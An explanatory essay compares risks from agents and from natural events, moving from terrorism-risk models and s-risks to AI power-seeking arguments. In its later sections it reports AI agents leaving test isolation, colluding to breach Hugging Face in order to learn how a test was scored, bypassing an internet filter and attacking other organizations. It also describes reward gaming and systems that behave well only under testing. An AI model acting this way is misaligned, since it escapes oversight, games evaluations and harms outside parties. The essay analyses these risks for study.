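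An attacker may also care about something other than the number of deaths. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studies a defender who must commit resources before the attacker chooses a target. He finds that the defender should minimize the attacker's largest possible gain, as the attacker measures it. Suppose the smaller site contains a parliament, so the attacker values each death there four times as much. If all 600 units are at the larger site, the attacker will strike the parliament and kill 400 people. If the government places 360 units at the larger site and 240 at the smaller one, both attacks are worth the same to the attacker. In Powell's model, the attacker then strikes the site where the defender loses less. Here that is the parliament, so knowing what the attacker values lets the government reduce deaths from 400 to 160.

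### Research, patience and misleading records

Security agencies often estimate the risk of terrorism with the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it would succeed, and consequence is the damage it would do if it did. The risk analyst Tony Cox criticized this method in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) showed that it can give bad advice even when the defender's probabilities are accurate, because attackers act on what they know, which may be more than the defender knows.

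In one of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the toll of B to 100,000, or reduce the toll of both to 200,000. An attacker who must choose immediately will choose B. Defending B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for defending both. If the attacker can first find out whether B would work, they will try A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Defending B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but defending both now saves 576,000, so the better defence depends on what the attacker can learn before choosing.

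Attackers can also wait. Suppose a building is short of guards one day in a hundred, and an attack has a 90% chance of success on such a day and a 5% chance on any other. An attack on a random day has about a 6% chance of success, but someone who watches the building and waits for a day when it is short of guards has a 90% chance. Brown and Cox point out that a defender cannot estimate vulnerability without knowing how patient the attacker is.

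Even a long record of attacks can mislead. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is nearly twice as likely to succeed as type A, whoever attempts it. Type A has the better overall record because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who saw only the bottom row would think type A four times as likely to succeed and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences drive both groups to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

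Defences can also give attackers information. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell describes the dilemma of a government that knows which of its sites are weak when its enemies do not. Reinforcing a weak site makes an attack there less damaging, but it may also reveal that the site is weak.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox and his colleagues prefer models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst result is least bad. This is sensible if the list of possible attacks is realistic, but a government that prepared only for the most devastating attack anyone could imagine might spend its whole budget on defending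 against smallpox, which hardly any group could obtain.

### What an agent wants, will do and can do

Analysts can judge which attacks are realistic by considering an agent's preferences, its willingness to act on them and its resources. In *Agential Risks*, an article on people and groups who might cause a global catastrophe, Torres (2016) describes cases in which one of these was missing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the planet would be better off without people but rejects violence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war and was willing to kill for it, but lacked the means. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 people. A state with a large nuclear arsenal has the means to kill many millions, but its leaders normally do not want to.

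Torres argues that researchers have paid too much attention to weapons and too little to the people who might use them. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres imagines two worlds. In one, nearly everyone has access to weapons that could destroy civilization, but the inhabitants are peaceful. In the other, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can use it, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons.

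The factors may be related, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose that 10% of extremist groups want to kill as many people as possible and 10% have the means. If the two were independent, 1% of groups would have both. But groups that want to kill many people are more likely to seek the means, so the true figure could be as high as 10%. Brown and Cox note that the standard risk formula ignores such connections.

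### Malice, indifference and error

Torres argues that anyone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This excludes almost all states and political terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have united Ireland by killing everyone in it. Some religious groups have sought to kill large numbers of people and others have committed mass suicide, but Torres found no major group that set out to kill all of humanity, including its own members. Individuals might be more dangerous in this respect, since some school shooters wanted to kill as many people as possible before dying.

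Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists three aims other than extinction that a group might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization and starting a global war. Pursuing any of these could cause more harm than the group intended.

An agent can also cause a catastrophe through indifference, as the Atlantic slave traders did. Torres thinks a machine far more intelligent than people would be more likely to destroy humanity because people were in the way of its goal than out of malice. Many businesses that pollute are also indifferent. Such agents also look for weak points, as when a company moves its factory to whichever country has the laxest pollution laws. But the company will usually stop polluting if a clean method becomes cheaper, whereas someone whose aim is the harm itself won't be satisfied by a harmless alternative.

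Agents can also cause harm by mistake. Torres cites a US government laboratory that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Torres also imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy the world and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody presses a button within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. This result depends heavily on the 1%, which Torres chose for illustration. If each person's chance were 0.01%, the total would be about 5%. Still, if many people had such power, error could be a greater danger than malice, because everyone makes mistakes and very few people want to end the world.

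An accident has a human cause but otherwise resembles a harm from chance. Nobody chooses which laboratory will accidentally release a virus, so past accident rates are a reasonable guide to future ones as long as laboratories keep working the same way. The rules for strategic threats therefore apply only to agents with a reason to get around other people's defences, which includes malicious agents and some indifferent ones.

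Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. The answer may often be a government or company that built something dangerous for ordinary reasons, and a search for people who want to destroy the world would miss it.

### Could a harm be worse than extinction?

Some writers worry less about extinction than about futures that contain vast amounts of suffering. They call the possibility of such a future an *s-risk*, short for suffering risk. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than all that exists now, so even today's factory farms don't qualify. He divides s-risks by their causes:

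| Type | Cause | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Agents pursue another goal and suffering is a by-product | An economy depends on artificial minds that can feel pain |
| Agential | Agents want to cause suffering | A powerful group takes revenge on its enemies |
| Natural | No powerful agent is involved | Wild animals suffer on many planets |

If people spread wild animals to other planets, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental.

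Such a future would arguably be worse than extinction. Extinction ends both suffering and happiness, so the future it leaves has a value of zero, while a future with much more suffering than happiness has a value below zero. Such a future could also have far more victims, because a civilization could keep creating beings who suffer.

How much worse it would be depends on how people compare happiness with suffering. If a year of misery is as bad as a year of happiness is good, then replacing a happy future with a miserable one of the same population and length is exactly twice as bad as replacing it with extinction. On this view, s-risks only double the worst possible harm, unless the miserable population would be larger. The difference is much greater for someone who thinks that preventing misery matters more than creating happiness, and Baumann says that the case for reducing s-risks is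 strongest on such views.

Agents might be especially likely to bring about such a future because some of them would aim for it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an online post about malevolence and fanaticism, observes that sadists enjoy inflicting pain and that fanatics may believe their enemies deserve it. A comment on the post adds that as agents' technology becomes more powerful, their preferences increasingly determine what the universe contains. When chance causes suffering, no one is aiming for it. A disease that causes agony usually ends in recovery or death, while a torturer can keep a victim alive to continue the torture.

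But enormous suffering doesn't require an agent. Baumann notes that wild animals make up the vast majority of beings that can feel, and that they face hunger, disease and predators. He considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other types only because nobody has seen signs of life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. He also describes his scenarios as informed guesses. They give reasons to think the worst possible harm is worse than extinction, but they don't establish how probable it is.

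### Deterring and bargaining with agents

The abilities that make agents dangerous also give other people ways to influence them. Suppose a group values a successful attack at 10, a failed attack at −5 and doing nothing at 0. If an attack has a 40% chance of success, its expected value to the group is 1, so the group attacks. If better defences reduce the chance to 30%, the expected value is −0.5, and the group does nothing. The defences therefore prevent all of the expected damage, unless the group finds an easier target, whereas the same reduction in the chance that a flood will breach a wall prevents only a quarter of the expected flood damage.

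Information deters attackers when it reveals strong defences, but it can also help them find weak ones. Brown and Cox suggest that well-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because they can see which attacks would fail and will not attempt them. Their own example only weakly supports this. If the attacker can research both A and B, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack succeeds. The chance of a successful attack therefore rises from 60% to 72%, which leaves the defender worse off.

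States have long relied on the threat of retaliation, as they do in nuclear deterrence. Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *Ecology of Terror Defense*, argue that such threats can no longer be the main way to contain enemies who are terrorists. Others say that terrorists are too fanatical to care about threats, or have no territory to strike in return. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, reply that states can still deter many terrorist groups by threatening their political goals, because even people who are prepared to die for a cause want it to succeed. This is persuasive for groups with political aims, but it gives little reassurance about someone who just wants as many people as possible to die.

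Other agents will accept a bargain. The comment on malevolence and fanaticism gives the example of selfish companies or governments whose methods cause suffering. People who want to prevent the suffering could pay them to use slightly less efficient methods, and both sides would gain. Such a deal is much harder to reach with an agent who values the suffering itself, because that agent counts less suffering as a loss. An agent may also stop after getting what it wanted, as the perpetrators of many mass atrocities since 1945 did.

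However, some terrible harms might occur only because agents can negotiate. Baumann warns that in an escalating conflict, one side might threaten to bring about the worst possible outcome to make the other side give in. If the threat fails, the threatening side may carry it out to protect its reputation.

### Natural harms with high ceilings

Threats and payments cannot influence an asteroid as they can an agent, but harms from chance can have upper limits as high as those of most harms from agents. The asteroid that struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide, and around three quarters of all species died out. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population. A planner who neglected such harms because nobody intends them would be making a serious mistake.

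Some natural threats also adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that works well today may be useless in twenty years. But bacteria become resistant only after exposure to a drug or something like it, whereas an attacker can plan a way around a defence that nobody has built yet.

Many threats have both natural and deliberate causes. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes a case in which a government must prepare for both biological attacks and natural outbreaks. Hospitals and vaccines can save lives in either event, but guards at a laboratory only help against people who might steal a virus. Some of the best defences may therefore be the same whether or not an agent is responsible.

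Natural harms are easier to forecast from past records than harms caused by agents. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests that natural processes have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given century. The chance is probably lower, since people live on every continent and can grow and store food. The rate at which large asteroids strike the Earth doesn't depend on what anyone wants or knows how to build. We can't get a comparable estimate for harms caused by agents from the fossil record, because the people who might cause a catastrophe in the coming century may have aims and weapons that nobody had before.

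## What follows if the agent's capabilities keep growing?

New weapons can make past losses a poor guide to future ones, even when an agent's aims stay the same. Suppose an armed group has a 5% chance each year of doing as much harm as it can. In the first year it could kill 100 people, and that number doubles every year. By the eleventh year it could kill 102,400, so the expected toll for that year is 5,120 deaths. Over the first ten years, the expected toll averages about 512 a year. A forecaster who knew that average exactly and used it to predict the eleventh year's toll would be too low by a factor of ten.

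Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the worst possible event may itself get worse over time. The paper is about advanced AI, where people discuss this problem most.

### How fast are AI systems improving?

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their *time horizon*. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes on half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview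 at 16 hours or more. METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

The January figures imply that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, which would still mean an eightfold increase every year. These figures measure task length, but nobody has shown that a system with twice the time horizon could do twice the damage.

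Ratings of hacking ability are closer to a measure of possible harm. In February 2026, OpenAI treated one of its models as a "High" cyber risk for the first time. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September it had placed GPT-6 Astra in the next category, "Critical". OpenAI is rating its own products, but the ratings suggest that the upper limit of what such systems could do is rising within months.

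### Harm on the scale of an AI system's power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explains why the harm an AI agent could do might eventually extend to everyone. He contrasts AI with technologies whose failures are passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. An AI system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from undoing the harm it causes. The power a system already has largely limits that harm, unless the system seeks more power, in which case it can raise the limit.

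His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking, science or persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
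4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will continue until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small disagreements about each premise can produce a change of that size. If each had a 60% probability given the earlier ones, the probability of all six would be about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%.

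The third and fourth premises depend on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps that the seekers could have used. Designers also often reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In a simulated boat race, a system that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly.

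Critics reply that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith thinks this is mostly because power is hard to get. Most people who never try to build a billion-dollar company would still cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. A better objection is that training might teach AI systems never to consider plans for gaining power. Carlsmith accepts that this could be easy, and he thinks this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

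People also have good reasons not to use an obviously dangerous system, so Carlsmith worries most about systems that behave well in tests. A system with long-term goals could achieve more of them once it is in use, which gives it a reason to appear safe until then. Companies and governments might also take risks to keep up with their rivals.

The first premise looks stronger than it did in 2021. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The fifth premise remains much more speculative. A loss of $1 trillion is roughly 1% of what the world produces in a year, so the damage in the fourth premise is very far from the permanent defeat of humanity.

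### Could safety measures make failure worse?

If the possible damage grows every year, postponing a failure may do more harm than good. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

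The argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure, which the paper defines as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures increase the power AI is likely to have by then. The fourth is that people should not do things they expect to make the world worse. It follows from these premises that people should not adopt the safety measures.

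To see how strong the effect could be, suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll grows by half with each year that passes without a failure. The table gives the expected toll of the first failure for different yearly chances of failure. In the last column, each year without a failure also brings a 50% chance that people find a way to prevent all future failures.

| Yearly chance of failure | Failure certain, no limit on deaths | Failure certain, at most 8 billion deaths | Possible lasting solution, no limit on deaths |
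|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 40% | 40,000 | 39,000 | 7,300 |
| 33⅓% | infinite | 122,000 | 6,700 |
| 10% | infinite | 300 million | 3,100 |

In the second column, lowering the yearly chance of failure raises the expected toll. Once that chance falls to a third, the toll grows as fast as the chance of reaching it shrinks, as in the St Petersburg game. In the last column, the same change lowers the expected toll, because the toll still grows by half each year but the chance that the danger remains also halves. Delay is worthwhile in this example whenever the yearly chance of a lasting solution is above one third. If the toll doubled every year, that chance would need to exceed one half.

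The argument therefore holds only if failure is certain, or at least if lasting solutions arrive slowly compared with the growth in damage. The damage must also keep growing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if the damage has a maximum, their reasoning applies only until the climber reaches a fatal height. Above that height, chalk can only give her more time alive. They doubt that the damage from AI has a maximum, because a sufficiently powerful system could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people for ever.

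### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, much as hitting a target a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard, while causing damage needs no such precision. Third, even if AI strengthens defences as fast as it strengthens attacks, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse will do more damage the later it happens.

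Carlsmith raises a similar problem about how much safety to require. A bridge doesn't have to withstand a nuclear attack, but a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone should be able to. As with the limits on industrial accidents, the permitted chance of failure must fall as the possible death toll rises.

These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. Even if the damage a failure would cause grows by half each year, each year's expected damage is at least a fifth lower than the previous year's. Nobody knows whether AI safety can improve that quickly, but the limits on human reliability don't rule it out, because people can also reduce the risk by relying on fewer dangerous systems or by no longer making them more powerful.

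### Is the first failure the right thing to measure?

Cappelen and colleagues consider an objection based on a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, and then a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is clearly right, so a safety measure can be worth having even if it makes the first failure worse.

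The reply is that real cases are less clear. The destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security, or AI that seems safe might attract more investment and so bring a catastrophe closer. Both are possible, but people would have to check whether such effects occur for each safety measure. The argument therefore no longer gives a general reason against safety, as Cappelen and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that such cases need careful study.

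Learning from failure also complicates the argument, because a company that investigates one accident may prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues say that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so considering many climbs changes nothing. That would be true if the climbs were independent, with no lessons carried from one to the next. But learning does not always favour safety measures. A measure that prevents only small accidents could do harm if one of those accidents would have persuaded people to stop building more dangerous systems.

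Others would focus on limiting the damage after a failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, but they warn that these may also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure is 1 in year one and doubles every year, so that a failure in year five does damage of 16. If a measure instead makes failure equally likely in year one or year nine, the average date is still year five, but the average damage is (1 + 256)/2, or 128.5.

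They concede one important exception. If someone fixes handles to the rock face, the climber will get higher before she falls, but she can also grab the handles on the way down, so her expected injury may be smaller. Their conclusion therefore applies only to measures that work like chalk, which let AI become more powerful without limiting what it can do when it fails.

### Two attempts to model AI losses

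All of these arguments depend on how likely large losses are. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models mathematically when an AI system might produce a heavy tail of losses. In the model, a number α represents something like computing power or the strength of attacks on the system. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss until α crosses a threshold, then jumps to a different state, causing a loss that depends on the size of the jump.

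In the main example, the size of the jump is the square root of how far α exceeds the threshold. A loss equal to the fourth power of the jump therefore grows with the square of that distance. If the distance has a tail exponent of 2, the loss has a tail exponent of 1 and an infinite mean.

This result depends on how α is distributed as well as on the threshold. If α followed a bell curve, values far above the threshold would be so rare that the mean loss would be finite. Perrier also considers a jump that becomes infinitely large as α falls towards the threshold. This can create a heavy tail without assuming one, but it makes a system that has barely crossed the threshold more harmful than one far beyond it, which would be odd if α measured computing power. The paper uses no data on AI, so it can show which assumptions lead to heavy tails but not whether losses from AI have them.

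Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate expected losses when there are few past events to count. One team writes detailed disaster scenarios. A separate group of insurance experts estimates how often each would happen and how much it would cost. An agency then multiplies the two figures for each scenario and adds up the results. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta.

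Suppose the experts think that one imagined disaster has a 1% chance each year and would cost $100 billion. That disaster adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relied mainly on past events, and had only a 20% chance of thinking of this disaster, would underestimate the loss by $800 million a year on average. Using separate teams also lets the experts reject frightening but implausible stories. But if the experts are as anxious as the writers, the process may exaggerate the danger.

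Carpenter and colleagues do not estimate the actual losses from AI. They assume that the average loss is finite and that extreme losses become rare quickly enough to exclude power-law tails, which leaves out the hardest case. Their model treats disasters as independent events that occur at a constant rate, although one successful attack may encourage others. They also point out that a hostile AI system might deliberately choose an attack people had not imagined. If its capabilities kept growing, the experts would have to revise their estimates repeatedly even if nothing had gone wrong.

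### What happened in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how the test was scored.

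Anthropic disclosed its own cases the same month. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the earliest dated to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems. In September, another OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

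The known damage was small compared with the disasters in the arguments above, and none of the incidents came anywhere near 10,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Hugging Face remained valuable enough for Nvidia to confirm in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*).

The incidents show that AI agents can gain access to outside systems while pursuing goals in ways nobody intended, and that developers may be slow to notice. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. These cases support the early steps of Carlsmith's argument, but they do not show that agents could keep power once people tried to take it away.

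Small damage so far does not show that the worst possible damage is small. Three years without an AI disaster would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a constant yearly risk above about 63%, and would be even weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). A count of real incidents involving the earlier model would therefore be a poor forecast for the later one.

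### Reasons to expect less harm

Sceptics argue that intelligence alone does not give a system much power over the physical world. Carlsmith agrees that a system may need computers, factories and slow experiments to become more capable, and that people could notice this activity. Ordinary business offers some evidence of bottlenecks. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bottlenecks give more reason to doubt that AI could quickly take over the world than to doubt that it could do great damage, since a system may be able to disable a power grid without being able to build one.

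Rival AI systems might also restrain one another. A system that tried to seize power would face governments and companies with their own AI, and perhaps other systems with conflicting goals. Carlsmith replies that competition among the powerful may not protect the weak. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what humans do. Rivals may also cooperate, especially if they are copies of the same model. About 500 agents stayed out of the Hugging Face attack but did not prevent it.

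Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that gradual progress gives people time to react. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that if AI systems tend to develop dangerous goals, people should see signs well before the problem becomes catastrophic, and are unlikely to keep building systems that fail so alarmingly. Events in 2026 partly support him. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

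Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough. A company that penalizes lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems can also better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. And people may fail to act on a danger they understand. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, but emissions were still warming the climate when Carlsmith wrote.

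### Lowering the probability or lowering the ceiling?

People can reduce the expected loss by making failures less likely or by limiting what a system can affect. Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a failure that would kill 1 million people, so the expected loss is 100 deaths. Training that makes the failure ten times less likely would reduce the expected loss to ten deaths, as would limiting the system so that a failure could kill at most 100,000 people.

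The limit is safer if the probability estimate is wrong. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 100 and the training has no effect, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths with the training and 1,000 with the limit. This matters for AI because a system that behaves well only during tests would make the training look more effective than it is.

Reducing the number of failures sometimes lowers the expected loss more than lowering the ceiling does. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the mean grows with the square root of the ceiling, so halving the ceiling reduces the expected loss by only 29%, while halving the number of failures reduces it by 50%. Lowering the ceiling helps more if the agent does as much harm as it can, because halving its power then halves the loss.

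Carlsmith describes several ways to limit a system's effects. Developers can keep it off the internet. They can also build specialized systems, since one that helps cure cancer does not need to be good at hacking or military strategy. But customers often want general systems that can act on their own, and companies that accept strict limits may lose business to those that don't.

A limit on the harm a system can do works only if the system cannot remove it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so they could do more harm than their developers thought. Limiting each system may not limit the total harm if hundreds of copies can act together. A limit that lets a system use a fixed share of its abilities also weakens as those abilities grow. If the damage a system could do doubled every four months, growth would cancel a tenfold reduction in about 13 months. A ban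 on connecting the system to weapons or laboratories would not weaken at that rate, but it would have to withstand increasingly capable attempts to get around it.

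## Should the distinction decide which risks come first?

A charity or ministry usually has to decide how to spend its next few million dollars, rather than which harm to end. The size of a harm doesn't settle how to spend the money, because the worst harms may also be the hardest to reduce.

Suppose a charity has $10 million. It could buy bed nets that protect people from malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on nets could save a life, so the money would almost certainly save about 2,000 people. Or it could fund a project that lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a million. If the disaster would kill a billion people, the project saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, so the nets are the better choice.

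If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the same project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Changing only the ceiling has made it four times as good as the nets. The two programmes are equally good if the disaster would kill two billion people. A charity that is unsure whether the ceiling is eight billion or the earlier, lower figure can average over both, and a one-in-seven chance of eight billion is enough to make the programmes equal.

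The comparison can depend more on how much the project changes the risk than on the choice of ceiling. If only people now alive count, the ceiling changes the cost per life by a factor of eight. Nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of something that has never happened. If the true change is one in ten million, each life costs ten times as much, or $12,500 even with the higher ceiling.

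The cost of saving a life also rises as a programme grows, because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. Suppose each $10 million grant lowers the chance of the disaster by half as much as the one before. With eight billion lives at stake, the cost per life is $1,250 for the first grant, then $2,500, $5,000 and $10,000. A charity should therefore fund work on the disaster first and switch to nets after two or three grants, even though the disaster is still by far the larger harm.

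Early work on a remote danger can be a bargain for the same reason. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the first searches for dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, cost 14 cents per life saved in expectation. Astronomers have since found most of the largest asteroids that pass near the Earth, so the same money now buys much less safety.

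### Counting future generations

The 14-cent figure is so low because it includes people who have not been born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) imagines that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlements and digital minds.

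On these figures, the charity's $10 million project costs a tenth of a cent per life. The nets would save more lives per dollar only if the project's estimated effect were more than five million times too large. This is the main argument for putting the largest harms first. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future.

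In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord adds that the danger is high and few people work on it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and observes that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it. Governments and companies have little incentive to protect future people, who can't vote or pay for protection. If prevention is neglected, much of the cheapest work may still be undone. Even someone who doubts Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives would then have a reason to give the next dollar to preventing extinction.

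### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count as much as present ones, but he thinks the usual estimates of how many there will be are far too high.

One problem is that averting a catastrophe this century does not protect humanity in later centuries. Suppose that N people live in each century and that the chance of extinction in every later century is r. If people avert extinction now, humanity gains the rest of this century, the next century with probability 1 − r, the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of lives is

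N + N(1 − r) + N(1 − r)² + … = N/r.

The table applies this formula to the charity's project, which lowers this century's risk by one in a million for $10 million. It assumes 10 billion lives per century:

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives at stake | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^17 | a hundredth of a cent |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | $1 |
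| 1% | 1 trillion | $10 |
| 20% | 50 billion | $200 |

With a later risk of 20%, saving each life costs two million times as much as it would with no later risk. The project still looks better than the nets, but the nets are better if the project's estimated effect is more than 25 times too large.

This leads to what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. People who want more spending on preventing extinction often argue that the risk is very high. But if a high risk persists, surviving any one century is less valuable, because humanity will probably not last much longer anyway. To defend astronomical estimates of the value of preventing extinction, they also have to argue that the risk will soon fall and stay low. Ord argues that it will, but Thorstad doubts it.

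Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts may still place an astronomical value on preventing extinction. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it will fall to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of lives at stake is then about 10^14, and each costs ten cents to save. Thorstad's argument does show that nearly all of this value comes from the possibility of lasting safety, and nobody has much evidence about how probable that is.

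Thorstad applies similar corrections to a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. In one of their models, that risk is between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 7,000 per century, and each year of life costs between $18 and $50 to save. The nets cost about $100 per year of life. Thorstad's corrected figures for the same model depend on the total risk of extinction per century from all causes:

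| How long the programme lowers the biological risk | Total risk of 1% | Total risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In every century | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 |
| In this century only | $1,800–$5,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

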